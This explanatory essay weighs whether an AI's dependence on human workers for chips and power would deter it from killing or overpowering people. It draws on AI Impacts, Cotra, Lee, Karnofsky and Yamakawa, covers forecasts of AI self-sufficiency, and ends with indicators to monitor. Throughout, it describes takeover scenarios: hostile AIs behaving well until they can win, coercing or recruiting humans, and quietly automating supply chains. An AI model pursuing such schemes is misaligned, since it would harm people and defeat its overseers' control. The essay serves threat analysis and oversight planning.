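AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in an essay that an AI would hold back from killing everyone in order to protect itself. The essay responds to a scenario by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". The AI would probably not survive either, because the processors that run large AI models last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them exists only in the minds of engineers. An AI might be able to learn their work, but it could not be sure of that until it had done the work. Better robot hands would not be enough, since people with good hands still have to learn a trade.

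Suppose the AI needed 300 separate skills and was 99% sure it had each one. If the uncertainties were independent, the chance that it had all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. It might learn a missing skill after people were gone, but only if its hardware lasted long enough.

The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice. It is hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to see that it is making chips or maintaining its own power grid. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also predicts that people could see and attack a conventional robot industry before it was finished, partly because it would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy.

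One reader complained that the AI Impacts essay never looks at the problem from the AI's side and therefore misses partial solutions. For example, an AI without customers could switch off nine-tenths of its processors and keep them as spares. If each tenth lasted six years and unused chips did not deteriorate, the processors would last 60 years.

Electricity is much harder to store than chips. An AI that relied on the grid might have trouble within days if power station staff stopped working, but only after years if chip plant staff did. Power workers therefore provide more immediate protection. Chip workers would matter more if the AI had a power supply that could run for years without power workers.

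### When an AI might take the risk

Fear of destroying itself can restrain an AI only if it cares about its future. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. The essay adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek control over everyone. Such an AI is less likely to take over deliberately, but it could still do enormous harm in pursuit of a short-term goal.

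An AI that wanted to survive might kill people even though it depended on their labour. If it expected them to replace it within a month, a 5% chance of surviving without them could look better than none. It might also misjudge its own skills. An AI that had practised chip-plant repairs mostly in simulation could have gaps like the blind spot of the Go program KataGo, and might discover them only after the people who could have helped were dead.

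A more patient AI could wait. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines hostile AI systems that mostly behave well while companies make more of them and give them more responsibility. He compares them to a rebellious population that avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on its government and waits until it has a real chance of winning.

The argument that people would notice an AI practising is weaker if the AI waits for companies to automate industry. People would see AI systems running chip plants and power grids, but many would welcome this because automation makes money. AI Impacts calls it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it can recreate itself, yet companies that automated the supply chain one stage at a time would be running much the same test. Waiting is risky for the AI, though, since its developers might retrain it or a rival system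 might gain power first.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

An AI's need for human labour could discourage it from causing human extinction without preventing it from taking control. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* argues that an AI could rule people without robots by enslaving them, and would need its own robots only if it wanted to rule a world without people. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work.

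Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not have to be more intelligent than people to take control. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The number of copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They would have no bodies, but they could recruit human allies through promises or threats. His estimate relies on assumptions about how much computing power it would take to train and run such a system, so it is much less certain than the general point that software can act through people.

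AI Impacts replies that an AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, and that persuading all of them would be much harder than persuading a selected few. This is a good objection if the workers know they are serving a hostile AI and can refuse together. But an electrician who repairs a substation is just doing a job, and the same substation may supply a hospital and the electrician's own home. To use their labour as leverage, workers would have to recognise the danger, act together, and find a way to cut off the AI without cutting off everyone else.

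People may also come to depend on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it very hard to switch off because nothing else can do its work. For example, a power company that had dismissed its dispatchers might cause a blackout by shutting down the AI that replaced them. Backup systems, staff who still know the work and regular practice in switching over would make a shutdown less disruptive.

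Some people want to keep AI dependent on human labour. A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, suggested banning robots that can do physical jobs only people can do now: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". Yamakawa also thinks physical skill gives people bargaining power, which they might keep by delaying self-sustaining AI, but he warns that an AI intent on survival might resist. A ban would probably reduce the risk of extinction, but it would also give up the ordinary benefits of such robots and would not stop an AI from using people.

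### How many people AI would need

People are much better protected if AI depends on tens of millions of them than if it depends on a thousand. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute this. They disagree about how far the number could fall before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra describes a possible intermediate stage in which a thousand unskilled people maintain an AI population, wearing cameras and earpieces while the AI tells them what to do.

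Lee thinks AI could direct people in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he doubts that people would put up with it. When Cotra asked whether millions of robots could get by with only thousands of human helpers, he said no, but he was unsure whether they would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

If 30 million people do the work today, automating 99% of it would leave work for 300,000, and automating 99.99% would leave work for 3,000. But if the industry also became a hundred times larger, it would still need 30 million people after automating 99% of the work. Lee expects companies to do something like this, automating most of each job and then expanding the whole system.

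The number of people needed also depends on how the work is spread across sites. If the supply chain has 50,000 sites and each needs one person on call day and night, covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people per site working 40 hours each. That is 210,000 people in total, even if each is needed for only a few minutes a day. Robots that could handle every problem at nine-tenths of the sites would reduce the total to 21,000, but it might not fall at all if they did nine-tenths of the work at every site, because each site could still need someone on call.

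Cotra cares about these numbers because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people might find enough willing defectors, or coerce a small group. Coercing 30 million people scattered around the world would be much harder. The protection could therefore become very weak long before AI could do without people entirely.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, Cotra describes three thresholds for automating an industry. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce any output at all without people. It reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

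Farming has not reached even the first threshold. Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machines, but without people the machines would stand idle and there would be no harvest. The table shows how this could change on an imaginary farm where people and machines together produce 100 tonnes of wheat.

| Stage | People alone (tonnes) | Machines alone (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
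| Today | 8 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 8 | 1 |
| Parity | 8 | 9 |
| Supremacy | 8 | 101 |

At parity, this farm would still depend heavily on people, since the harvest would fall by 91% without them. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where a person working with a program can match another program only by accepting every suggestion their own program makes, so the person adds only cost.

An AI's survival depends mainly on the industry that produces AI, including chips, power stations and the machines that make them. Adequacy in this industry might be enough for a smaller population of AIs to survive. Suppose AI systems run on ten million chips that last five years each, and machines alone could make 100,000 chips a year. After people disappeared, the number of chips would fall to 500,000 and stay there, as long as the machines could also replace everything else that wore out. To meet Cotra's definition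 of self-sufficient AI, the population would then have to be able to grow.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not be very surprised if it already had. She thinks parity could follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would probably need far less data to learn physical skills, so automating AI production would then depend mostly on deploying them widely and building enough robots. Adequacy could be hard to spot because no company would hand an industry to machines that could barely run it.

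### The forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten. In their debate that year, Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate software and physical work at the same time while AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee bases his forecast mainly on years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread more slowly than their early success suggested. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

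This is plausible for such a large number. Going from 50,000 humanoids a year, roughly the output forecast for 2026, to 100 million takes about 11 doublings. That would take a little over six years if output doubled every seven months, the recent rate, 11 years if it doubled every year, and 22 years if it doubled every two years, the rate for solar panels and smartphones. However, an AI that needed to maintain only a few chip plants and power stations might manage with far fewer robots.

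The larger disagreement is about when the countdown starts. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots had bodies as good as people's and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs follow predictable trends once production takes off, but thinks repairability does not. He said Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was still very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

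That example supports a wide range of dates more than Lee's low probability for the next 20 years. If nobody can predict how long the last step will take, it could also be quick. Cotra's five-year possibility seems very unlikely because humanoids still struggle to connect cables, and chip plants still rely on people to replace many parts. Her ten-year forecast allows more time for construction, but it also depends on AI learning physical work much faster than today's robots do.

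### Yamakawa's 21 technologies

Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that he thinks AI would need to sustain itself. Seven concern hardware, from self-diagnosis and spare parts to self-replication. Three concern energy and materials, two sensing, four learning, and five communication and ethics. He asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of each from 1 (people could solve it within months or a few years) to 5 (it might take more than a century). They gave separate ratings for four situations: with full human help, with remote human help, on Earth without help, and in space without help.

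Yamakawa ran the exercise five times, three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini. In four runs, the difficulty rose as human help decreased. In the second Gemini run, the difficulty fell, and most tasks seemed easiest for AI systems alone in space, where they might take only a few decades. He offers possible reasons, such as plentiful sunlight and fewer regulations, but the reversal suggests that the ratings are not reliable. He also warns against trusting them too much.

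His estimate of more than a century also applies to AI that must develop these technologies without human help, but companies are now spending heavily to develop many of them. He concludes that the process might take several decades with full human support. This shorter estimate is closer to Lee's forecast, but it comes from the same chatbots and adds little evidence for the forecast.

The list is still a useful reminder of how many different abilities AI would need, but its items are very unequal. One includes maintaining chip factories, which involves thousands of specialised jobs, while another, reinforcement learning, is already widely used. An AI could also keep a power station running without good ethical judgement. Counting how many of the 21 technologies exist would therefore be a poor measure of how close AI is to independence.

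### What to watch

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what evidence would change their minds about the robot route. Cotra would like graphs of how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. If robots have poor hands, she wants to know whether engineers lack the knowledge to build better ones or nobody has found better ones worth paying for. Lee would also watch how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair.

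| Indicator | Evidence for an earlier date | Evidence for a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Steady gains in touch and fine control | Little progress even with generous funding |
| Repair | Longer working lives and cheaper repairs | Frequent trips back to the factory |
| Humanoid output | Rapid growth, with robots filling more kinds of job | Better robots in general, but few humanoids |
| Staff at each stage of AI production | Steady decline towards zero | A small group of workers that machines cannot replace |

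Cotra would count any machine that took over part of AI production as a warning sign, while Lee considers humanoids a better sign because he expects specialised robots to keep needing human helpers. Cotra would therefore give more weight than Lee to a chip plant that cut its staff by 90% with robots bolted to the floor.

Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, the 2026 figures support Cotra, because shipments in the first nine months were more than double the 2025 total. But few of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to factories or warehouses, so the growth is weak evidence that humanoids can fill more jobs. Makers have not published the repair costs needed to test Lee's main argument.

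Companies could track the hours of human work per chip or per megawatt-hour, the longest time each plant has run with nobody inside, and the number of people who can fix its rare faults. Governments could combine these figures across the supply chain, since each company knows only its own part. They would need the figures for each stage as well as the total. If nine stages needed nobody and the tenth needed 5,000 specialists, the AI would depend only on those specialists.

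Cotra suggests that an AI attempting to take over would try to become more self-sufficient, which people could watch for. Inspectors might look for robots, power equipment or chip-making tools that no customer had ordered. They should also pay attention when one AI system gains control of several stages of production that used to have separate operators, even if every step is legal and profitable. Utilities and hospitals could practise running without AI for a day to find out whether they could still operate if it were switched off.
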